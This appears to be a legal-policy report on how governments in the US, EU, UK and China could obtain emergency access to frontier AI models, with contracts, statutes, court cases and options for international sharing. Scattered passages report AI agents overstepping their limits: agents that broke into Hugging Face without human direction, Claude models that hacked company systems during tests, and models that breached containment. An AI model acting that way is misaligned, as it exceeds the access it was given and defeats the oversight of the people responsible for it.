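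Examiners should therefore sign a confidentiality agreement that continues after they leave, and perhaps accept a year's ban on working on the same kind of system for a competitor. A longer ban, or one covering the whole industry, would make it hard for CAISI to hire good examiners. The Act does cover private-sector employees assigned to an agency under one federal exchange programme, but those who come from an AI company should still stay away from rival developers' material, as should engineers whom a developer places inside an agency to support its own model.

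Classification causes the opposite problem, because it keeps information from people who need it. Government testers may use a classified test to find a flaw in a model, while the engineer best able to fix it has no security clearance. Some of a developer's best engineers may be foreign nationals, whom the government rarely clears. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer that challenges an emergency order everything the commerce secretary relied on, but the bill doesn't explain how this would work with classified evidence.

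Each developer should have several cleared engineers and at least one cleared lawyer before an emergency, since clearances can take months. Officials should also write an unclassified summary of every classified finding that leaves out the sources but contains enough detail to fix the problem. They could test the summary by giving it to a CAISI engineer who hadn't seen the classified finding. If that engineer couldn't reproduce the flaw, the developer's engineers probably couldn't either. Six hours seems a reasonable deadline for the summary.

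Officials also have a practical reason to keep classified questions off the developer's ordinary servers. If a stored conversation contained classified information, the developer might have to lock its engineers out of the logs they were using to trace the attack.

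## What United States law already allows

A developer that has promised emergency access may still refuse when officials request it. Their options then depend first on the kind of agreement the two sides signed, and then on which compulsory powers apply. Under American law, the government has several ways to restrict a model or collect records about it, but few ways to make a developer provide a working model for testing.

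### Three kinds of agreement

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do. Courts usually won't enforce one, although a judge could treat it as a contract if the parties exchanged firm promises and meant to be bound. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are memoranda, and outsiders can't tell whether any of their terms are binding without seeing the texts.

A cooperative research and development agreement lets a federal laboratory, such as NIST, work with a company. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money. The law behind these agreements protects the company's trade secrets and lets the agency withhold the results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the company. That would help protect CAISI's own test results, which the general exemption for business secrets covers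 less clearly. A court could enforce such an agreement as a contract, but companies often promise research effort rather than delivery by a deadline, and can usually leave at short notice.

Under a procurement contract, the company must provide the service the government pays for. The standard disputes clause requires the company to keep working while the two sides argue about a claim, so a dispute should not interrupt access during an emergency. Many reported defence deals use Other Transaction agreements, which don't include that clause automatically, so negotiators would have to add it.

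### A refusal at hour three

Suppose a developer has promised to give CAISI a reduced-safeguard version of a model within six hours. Three hours in, the developer's general counsel decides that the trigger has not been met and stops the work.

If a company breaks a promise of access made in a memorandum, officials can call the chief executive, publicize the refusal or turn to a compulsory power. A procurement contract also lets them direct the company to continue, terminate the contract for default and charge the company for the extra cost of buying elsewhere. These remedies work better for goods such as trucks than for model access, because nobody else sells the model that caused the emergency and damages a year later won't help the examiners. A judge can hear an urgent request the same day, but courts are reluctant to order a company to perform a contract, especially when they would have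 to supervise technical work.

The contract should therefore leave the developer as little as possible to do after activation. If CAISI's accounts already work and the reduced-safeguard version is in storage, a developer that wants to refuse has to cut off access, which is harder to explain afterward than a delay. The contract could also require the developer to pay a set sum for each hour of delay, though a court would enforce this only if the sum was a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment.

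Developers have a similar problem if officials break the terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's limits on military use of its Claude models as "purely contractual". The company can't enforce them technically and can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. A developer in that position might not learn of a breach until months later. Even then, the court that hears most contract claims against the government can generally award money but can't order officials to stop.

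### Compulsory powers and the 24-hour test

The table tests each power against the same question.

| Power | What it mainly does | Could it give examiners a working model within 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: priority order | Moves a government order ahead of other customers' | Possibly, if the developer already supplies that version |
| Defense Production Act: compelled contract or allocation | Makes a company accept work, or controls how it distributes goods and services | Possibly, but courts have hardly tested it |
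| Defense Production Act: information power | Obtains reports and records | Doubtful |
| Export-control letter | Restricts who may receive a technology | No |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocks or regulates dealings with a foreign interest | Very unlikely |
| Subpoena | Obtains documents and testimony | No |
| Search warrant | Lets agents seize or copy evidence | Perhaps the weights, but not help running them |
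| All Writs Act order | Makes a third party help carry out a court order | Unlikely if the developer objects |

### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act comes closest to letting the government compel access. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates two powers in it. The first lets the president require a company to fill a government order before anyone else's, and the government uses it regularly, including for software. The second lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary, or make a company accept a contract. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, except for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

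Commerce Department rules give a company as little as six hours to accept or reject an order placed for emergency preparedness, so speed is not the main obstacle. The Defense Production Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an attack on hospitals could qualify.

By default, the rules let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, so the harder question is whether the company already supplies what the government is asking for. The public version of a model is clearly an existing product, so a priority order suits operational access well. A model that engineers would have to retrain to remove its safeguards looks much more like a new product.

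A stored reduced-safeguard version falls somewhere in between. Developers often provide such versions to CAISI, so the government could argue that providing them is an existing service. Developers could answer that they provide them for research and have never offered them for sale. A developer that signed a protocol promising such a version would strengthen the government's argument, so its lawyers may well object to that clause.

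Some agencies, including FEMA, believe the Defense Production Act can force companies to make things they don't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, which makes judges sceptical when agencies claim vast powers from ambiguous laws, supports his view. But the allocation power is worded very broadly, and a judge might find that it lets the government require a company to supply an existing model on new terms.

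A developer would probably obey an order first and sue afterwards, because defying it is a crime and a court might take days to suspend it. The government could therefore obtain a model within 24 hours even if a judge later found the order unlawful.

Title VII of the act contains a separate power to obtain information. President Biden used it in an executive order, since rescinded, to make developers report on their training, safety tests and model weights. The provision also mentions inspecting premises and property, so officials might argue that it covers testing a model, but that argument would be weak because the power exists to help administer the act, not to investigate emergencies in general.

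Another section protects companies from liability for what they do to comply with an order under the act, even if the order turns out to be invalid. It doesn't cover help that a company volunteers. A developer that had to slow its service to paying customers to free up computing power might therefore prefer an order to a request, and a protocol could let it ask for an order.

Most of these powers may soon lapse. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, a summary of the current stopgap funding law, shows that the law extends the Defense Production Act only until 11 December 2026, the day the 2015 information-sharing law expires. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes an earlier lapse in October and November 2025. The liability protection and the section on voluntary agreements between companies do not expire. But if the rest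 lapses, officials could no longer issue the priority orders that the liability protection is meant to cover.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department uses an "is informed" letter to notify a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It has often sent these letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The June letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

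Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's legal basis. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, which is ill-suited to restricting Canadians. It also cited a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology. Neither provision settles what Anthropic was exporting, and the legal analysis differs for a model's weights, its outputs and access to it.

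The government's case is strongest for weights, because they are the technology itself. If Anthropic gives the weights to a foreign engineer in California, that probably counts as a "deemed export" to the engineer's country. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so this reasoning applies to some of the company's staff but almost none of its customers.

Whether the rules cover a model's outputs is a closer question. As Rozenshtein points out, they define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. That could justify controlling certain answers, but it is a weaker reason to ban the whole model. The letter also didn't mention outputs or identify any controlled items they might help someone build.

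The legal case is weakest for access. In 2016 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

The deemed-export rule leaves out finished programs, even though engineers can work backwards from them to the source code. This weakens the argument Commerce could make that the rule should cover use of a model because a rival can copy many of its abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers, known as distillation. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law didn't already cover it.

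Commerce's authority therefore seems to have been sound over foreign staff who handled the weights but doubtful over everyone else. The courts may never rule on the question. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes. Legion, a legal-technology company with Canadian staff, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

Even a lawful letter can't compel access, and only gives officials a way to bargain for it by offering a licence on condition that CAISI tests the model. Anthropic promised earlier access as part of the settlement in June, but the controls had lasted 18 days by then. A company with an internal model it never meant to sell, like the one in the Hugging Face break-in, would have much less to lose by refusing.

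To keep a future letter from shutting out foreign engineers during a repair, Commerce could license named staff in advance.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies once the president declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad. It lets him block or regulate dealings in property that a foreigner has an interest in, and the Treasury has used it to ban some cloud services to Russia. It could support an order to cut off a foreign hacking group.

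The act would be a poor basis for a ban like the one in June. Harvard Law Review notes that it exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and Legion made that argument in its lawsuit. The act is an even poorer basis for examination access, because officials would have to find a foreign interest in a model that an American company built and runs on its own servers.

### Subpoenas and search warrants

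A subpoena orders a company to produce records or a witness. The company usually has days or weeks to comply and can ask a judge to narrow the demand. CAISI has no general subpoena power over AI companies, so another agency or a grand jury would have to issue the subpoena. The subpoena could cover test reports and some logs, but not a running model.

A search warrant is much faster. A federal judge can approve one by telephone, and agents can copy electronic files and study them later. The agents need probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime or something used to commit one. The developer doesn't have to be a suspect. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a search of a student newspaper's offices for photographs of other people's crimes.

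If intruders were using a model to break into hospitals, investigators could probably get a warrant for the intruders' sessions. They might also persuade a judge that the model's weights were relevant, but that would be harder. A model acting on its own is a different problem, because computer-crime law mostly covers what people do intentionally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction, so it isn't obvious that anyone committed a crime. But before the companies traced the attack, investigators could reasonably have suspected a human hacker.

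Even if officials had the weights, they would need the developer's engineers to help run them. They would need another court order to get that help from an unwilling company.

### The All Writs Act and the Apple dispute

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders that help carry out their other orders. In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two lines. The work was minor, and the company regularly used the same kind of recording device.

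In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California went further and ordered Apple to write software that would disable an iPhone's protections against guessing the passcode. One of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting had used the phone, and the FBI had a warrant to search it but couldn't unlock it. Apple refused to write the software, arguing that it would endanger other customers and that the government couldn't force the company to write code. The FBI dropped the case 41 days after the order because an outside party had found a way to unlock the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

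In another case that Rozenshtein describes, a magistrate judge in New York rejected a similar request. He wrote that the government was asking for "authority that Congress chose not to confer".

A demand to remove a model's safeguards would resemble the demand on Apple, since engineers would have to build a dangerous tool that didn't already exist. A demand for a stored version would be closer to the telephone case. But officials would still need a warrant or another court order for the All Writs Act to support, and a developer that fought the demand could easily delay it beyond 24 hours.

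### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came close to using the Defense Production Act against an AI developer in February 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to remove all its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

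On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He warned that the Pentagon would otherwise either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The administration then apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat, as Lawfare reported, and chose the supply chain risk label.

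President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), the Pentagon made two designations under different statutes, so the company had to bring two cases. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
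|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, with one of three judges dissenting |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, and the government had no sound basis for fearing sabotage | The Pentagon had ample support for finding a covered risk |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
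| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

MeriTalk reported that Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April, the government appealed an earlier injunction from Lin to a different appeals court.

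In its September decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit relied partly on the finding that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The court also cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation under way abroad. On that reasoning, if a developer negotiates limits on emergency access, a safeguard that works as designed or an objection to a new use in a crisis could become evidence for excluding the company. CCIA, a technology industry group, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain.

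The statute requires the agency head to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. A protocol could give developers some protection by treating its own steps, such as a second opinion from the named assessor, as less intrusive measures to try first. Exclusion would not help examiners in any case, because it removes the model from government when they need to test it.

### Searches

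The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. The government can inspect a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing, without a warrant. In 2015 the Supreme Court declined to treat hotels as one of these industries. It held that before Los Angeles police could inspect a hotel's guest register, the hotel must have a chance to object and have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. AI developers have even less history of inspection, so a court would probably give them at least the same protection.

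Courts allow searches without a warrant in emergencies, and officials could argue that an attack in progress leaves no time to go to a judge. That might justify looking at an intruder's current session, but it would be much harder to justify three days of tests on a model that the developer had already paused. A developer can also consent to a search, which is one of the best reasons to have an agreement. The consent should specify what officials may examine, for how long, and whether the developer can withdraw it partway through.

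### Taking property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. The case concerned test data that the pesticide maker Monsanto had given to a regulator. The court found that disclosing the data could be a taking if the government had promised to keep it confidential. A written promise of confidentiality in a protocol would therefore help a developer claim compensation if officials broke it.

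It is less clear whether copying the weights is itself a taking. The developer would still have its original and could go on selling access, so the government could argue that it had taken nothing. The developer could answer that much of a trade secret's value comes from nobody else having it, and that keeping a permanent copy is closer to seizing a machine than to inspecting one. The developer's argument gets stronger the longer officials keep the copy and the more they use it for their own work. But the usual remedy for a taking is payment afterwards, so the Takings Clause probably wouldn't stop the transfer. The weights of a leading model would also be difficult to price.

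### Speech

Developers might also argue that a demand for a model violates the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression. If choosing how a model should behave is a similar editorial decision, an order to retrain it to assist with mass surveillance would force a company to express views it rejects. The government would reply that a model is a tool whose functions Congress can regulate.

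In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They draw on a 1990s case about encryption software, in which judges distinguished code that people read from code that only a machine uses. That case doesn't bind other courts, so the question remains open.

Examination access seems the easiest to defend on free-speech grounds because the developer publishes nothing and officials only observe how an existing model behaves. A free-speech objection would be stronger if the government made engineers build a version without safeguards. Restriction orders raise a separate problem because they stop a company from offering a model and its users from getting answers. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing system for releases if it had proper procedures. An unexplained letter demanding immediate compliance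 would be harder to defend.

A motive to punish can also make an otherwise lawful action unconstitutional. In the California case, Lin relied on officials' public statements, which criticized Anthropic's "arrogance". An activation order with a written finding about a specific danger would be much easier to defend in court, particularly if the officials involved had not recently insulted the company in public.

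### What a contract can secure and what needs a statute

If a developer is willing, a contract can cover most of what an emergency requires. It can set deadlines, require the developer to keep accounts and a stored version of the model ready and to continue working during a dispute, and record the developer's consent to inspections. It should be separate from any contract for operational use, so that a dispute over military terms doesn't end CAISI's access. The government would have to pay for the service, though a modest yearly fee for staying ready might be enough. A paid contract would give officials firmer rights than they have under a memorandum.

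A contract can't bind a developer that never signs it or lets it expire. It also wouldn't stop other parts of the government, such as the export-control bureau or the Pentagon, from acting on their own. The president could direct every agency to try the protocol first, but could revoke that direction just as easily. Only Congress could bind all agencies to trying the protocol first.

Agencies also generally can't promise to cover unlimited losses, because they may not commit funds that Congress hasn't approved. A developer that wants full protection against customers' lawsuits would therefore need a statute, or an order under the Defense Production Act while that act's powers remain in effect.

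Congress would also have to pass a law to give examiners reliable access to models when developers refuse it. Mark and Scher argue that new controls on AI need clear authority from Congress because courts distrust broad claims of power based on old laws. The statute could be narrow. It might require the largest developers to keep a reduced-safeguard version of each leading model ready and to let CAISI test it on their premises within a set number of hours of a written finding.

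## Law outside the United States, and sharing access between governments

The European Union has given its executive, the European Commission, a clear right to test frontier models. Congress hasn't given American officials one, and British officials still depend on developers' consent. Most frontier models belong to American companies, so an order from the US government can cut off foreign testers during an emergency.

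### How the EU can demand a model

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate them, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties to reduce large-scale risks. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control among these risks.

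The full route to a model has four steps. The first is a "qualified alert", which a panel of 60 independent experts can send to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 votes on a full panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) then gives the AI Office two weeks to decide whether to act. If the office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when the answer arrives.

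The next step is a request for documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* sets no standard deadline, so each request includes its own deadline and a warning about fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers.

Officials can evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough or if they want to investigate a large-scale risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) are much more specific, listing the weights, the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while testers are using it. Officials can ask for as much access as the developer's employees have. The rules don't make clear whether access to the weights includes taking a copy.

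Under Article 93, the Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. As enacted, the article also lets the Commission demand specific safety measures to address a large-scale risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.

### How fast the route could run

The table estimates how long officials would take to get access. Only the two weeks for processing an alert come from the rules.

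| Step | Limit in the rules | Full route | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drafts an alert and votes | None | 7 days | Skipped |
| AI Office decides what to do | Two weeks | 14 days | Skipped |
| Developer supplies documents | Set in the request | 21 days | Skipped |
| Officials consult member states and order access | None | 10 days | 2 days |
| Developer opens the model | Set in the order | 7 days | 2 days |
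| Total | | 59 days | 4 days |

The shortest route is to investigate without waiting for an alert. This looks lawful because Article 92 allows investigations of large-scale risks "in particular" after an alert, rather than only after one. Officials must consult the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives, but the article sets no minimum time for this. A protocol could name a duty contact in each country and let the Board reply by phone.

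Weekend delays are harder to avoid, because time limits under the Act start on the next working day. If the Commission had ordered access at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the time the American letter reached Anthropic, the developer's time limit would not have started until Monday. A voluntary protocol could remove this delay by having the developer promise to count in hours from when it receives the order.

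As in the United States, restricting a model may be quicker than examining it. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This power might therefore be unavailable if a model is dangerous but its developer has met every duty under the Act.

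A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Article 92 doesn't authorise officials to enter the developer's premises and take what they need. The threat of a fine might persuade a hesitant company on the first day, but it wouldn't make a company that had decided to fight hand over its model within hours.

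### Confidentiality when the tester is also the regulator

The Commission can have outside experts test a model. It may keep a standing list of experts or appoint members of the scientific panel directly, and choosing them beforehand would save days. The experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols, and the developer can object if it doubts their independence.

The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity. This protects the test methods but removes a record the developer could use to spot a stolen account. The Commission could instead keep the log itself and show the developer any suspicious entries.

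Developers have another reason to be wary, because the AI Office can both test their models and build a case for fining them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. The Commission would find it hard to promise never to use emergency material for enforcement, because the legal purpose of much of its access is to enforce the Act. It could more easily promise to keep emergency testers separate from the staff who prepare fines, and to formally request the evidence again if it opened a case.

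An institute run by a single EU country, such as Germany, would not have this conflict if it did not regulate. But the Article 92 power belongs to the Commission, so a national institute would need either the developer's consent or an appointment to test on the Commission's behalf.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has so far asked questions about the summer's incidents but has not announced an evaluation of any model. It was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in ten days earlier, and Anthropic had just announced that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

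The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient. The office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions.

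In early December, more than four months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission hasn't yet shown that it can move faster, though this delay is a poor guide to how it would act during an attack, because the break-ins were over and its powers had only just taken effect.

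Staffing may also slow it down. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

### Does the AI Act cover internal tests?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiries as a test of whether the law covers models that escape. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises that report's opposing views. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act clearly doesn't apply to testing and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

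The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares (2026) for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the duties of advanced developers run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. On this view, a developer could break the Act by taking poor precautions during a test, even if nothing escaped. The difficulty, according to Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on the market.

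The Hugging Face case may not settle the question clearly, because it involved two kinds of model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, during the break-in, so the Commission can argue that at least one of the models was a product. Its argument would be weaker for the unreleased research model.

Even under the unnamed official's reading, officials could demand emergency access to a model that had escaped and done damage, but not to one that had tried to escape and failed. A voluntary protocol could cover both cases, as long as the developer agreed that giving access would not mean conceding that the Act applied.

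### What Britain could do without consent

UK AISI had no legal power to insist when Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 in September.

In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* reported that several other MPs supported it, and that the bill was still going through Parliament in July. Backbench amendments often fail, so anyone drafting a British protocol should check the bill's latest text. Even if the amendment passed, it would only let ministers turn off a model, and would not give UK AISI the right to test it.

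The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 might give ministers that right. Part 2 lets the government make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in the case of war or terrorism, national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to health services, energy supplies and communications, so a large attack on hospitals could qualify. It would be harder to show that a theft of model weights qualified if it had harmed nobody.

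Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including requisitioning property. In principle, they could require a developer to keep its logs, give UK AISI access to a model and lend engineers to help. Ministers would have to show that the need was urgent, that existing law might be too slow or too weak, and that each measure was proportionate. The regulations would lapse seven days after ministers laid them before Parliament unless both Houses approved them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers didn't use these powers during the COVID-19 pandemic, so they would probably hesitate to use them over an AI model.

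The bigger limit is where the companies and their servers are located. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where British regulations could bind its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI also have offices in Britain, but an order to a British office can't secure access to a server in the United States if the American parent company refuses. Officials could still draft regulations in advance, which would save time and let developers know what to expect.

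### China's broader powers

Chinese developers are less able to refuse government access. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services require companies to cooperate with official inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and provide technical and data support. Reporting rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within an hour. The national emergency plan, revised in 2025, mentions AI security risks.

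None of these sets out steps or deadlines for testing a model, though officials with such broad powers may not think they need any. The 2023 measures also exempt technology that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, which leaves a gap for internal models similar to the one lawyers see in the EU's Act.

### When an American order shuts out an ally

Under the June order, UK AISI's non-American staff would have needed an American licence to use Fable 5 again. They were among the few people outside Anthropic who already knew the model's safeguards well, so they could have given Washington a quick second opinion on Amazon's jailbreak.

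The Commerce Department could prevent this by licensing allied institutes before an emergency. The licence should cover an institute's whole staff, since export rules depend on each person's nationality. A licence for British citizens would exclude an Indian or Australian engineer on the British team. Commerce could also promise that a later restriction order would leave the licence in force unless the order named the institute and gave a reason. A licence would not help examiners if the developer switched its models off for everyone, as Anthropic did in response to the June letter, so the developer would also need to keep a separate test service running for them.

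It is also unclear what developers may share abroad when there is no emergency. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it is not known whether the unpublished US framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If the "other trusted partners" in Executive Order 14409 include allied institutes, those institutes might have to wait a month for each new model, and they would have no experience with it if an emergency occurred during that month.

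The threshold for coverage is classified, so an ally can't tell on its own which models the framework affects. American officials could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a short statement of when developers may share covered models, and with which named institutes.

Some European bodies have received offers of access. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That may help the agency in normal times, but the offer wouldn't protect its access if the US government ordered Anthropic to end it.

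### Three ways to share access

Suppose an American company's model is attacking hospitals in France and Britain. The company couldn't meet every demand if the US government ordered it to shut down every copy, the European Commission ordered it to keep one running for tests, and the British government wanted British hospitals to keep using the model to patch their software.

Under a joint protocol, the governments would agree beforehand on a common trigger, a combined test team and a rule for settling such conflicts. In this case, the rule might be to shut down public access, keep one isolated copy for examiners, and let verified defenders use a closely monitored service. This arrangement is best for the developer because it would have one set of instructions. The protocol would probably take years to negotiate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed an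 initiative led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, and that 20 other countries have signed it, but that Washington opposes international regulation.

Alternatively, one government could lead the examination and share its findings, so that there are fewer copies and fewer people handling secrets. The developer's home government is the obvious choice because it has the closest relationship with the developer and the strongest legal authority over it. But it may care less about harm abroad, or be in a dispute with the company. In June, the US government didn't give even Anthropic written details of its concern, so allies could not have counted on receiving them.

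Air crash investigations offer another pattern. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country where the manufacturer is based can send a representative. This gives the main role to the government whose people were hurt. But an AI attack can hit 20 countries in an hour, so a protocol would need another way to choose the lead government, such as picking the one with the most victims or the first one able to start testing.

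With parallel agreements, each government signs its own terms with each developer. This is the closest option to what exists now, and new governments can join without reopening existing agreements. But the agreements don't resolve a conflict unless they contain matching clauses. They also multiply the work. If each test team needs three of the developer's engineers and only ten know the model well, the developer can support only three governments at once. Any government that held its own copy of the weights would increase the risk of theft.

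| Arrangement | Who examines the model | If two governments disagree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint protocol | A combined team | A rule agreed beforehand decides | Slow to negotiate |
| Lead government | The leader, which shares its findings | The leader directs the tests, but others can still restrict the model at home | Allies depend on the leader's speed and candour |
| Parallel agreements | Each government separately | The developer has to choose | Duplicated work and more copies to protect |

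A practical compromise would be parallel agreements with an identical annex on conflicts. The United States and Britain could start, since CAISI and UK AISI already work together, and the EU could join later. The annex might contain these terms:

- The developer tells both duty desks about a conflicting instruction within an hour, unless the law forbids it.
- Officials from both governments speak within two hours.
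- Until they agree, the developer pauses the disputed activity but keeps the model and its logs.
- Each government can restrict use in its own territory, but it asks the other before demanding a worldwide shutdown.
- One test team runs the model on the developer's servers, and the other government can send questions and observers.
- The test team shares its findings within six hours, leaving out classified details.

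Pausing isn't always safer, because defenders may be using the model when the dispute begins. The annex should therefore let them continue on a separate service unless that service is causing harm.

An annex can't override national law. If an American order carries criminal penalties and a European one carries a fine that would take at least three weeks to impose, the company will almost certainly obey the American order first. The Commission could reduce the conflict by accepting tests in the United States, with its own experts watching, instead of requiring a copy of the model to be sent to Europe. The US government would have to let those experts in, including the foreign nationals among them.

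## Time limits, appeals and protection against abuse

An emergency access protocol would let officials demand a company's most sensitive property based on a one-page finding. They might keep that access long after the emergency, since they can always propose another test. They might offer to keep quiet about a model's failures if the developer changes something unrelated, or treat a rival more leniently even though its model is just as capable. A developer might also sign "voluntary" terms only because it fears the consequences of refusing.

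### The argument that the US already licenses models

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the White House framework is already voluntary in name only. In Adam Conner's view, several steps together created a licensing system, though none did so alone. The government now influences which standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

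OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 is his best evidence. The company had planned an open launch for 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI said that such a process should not become permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

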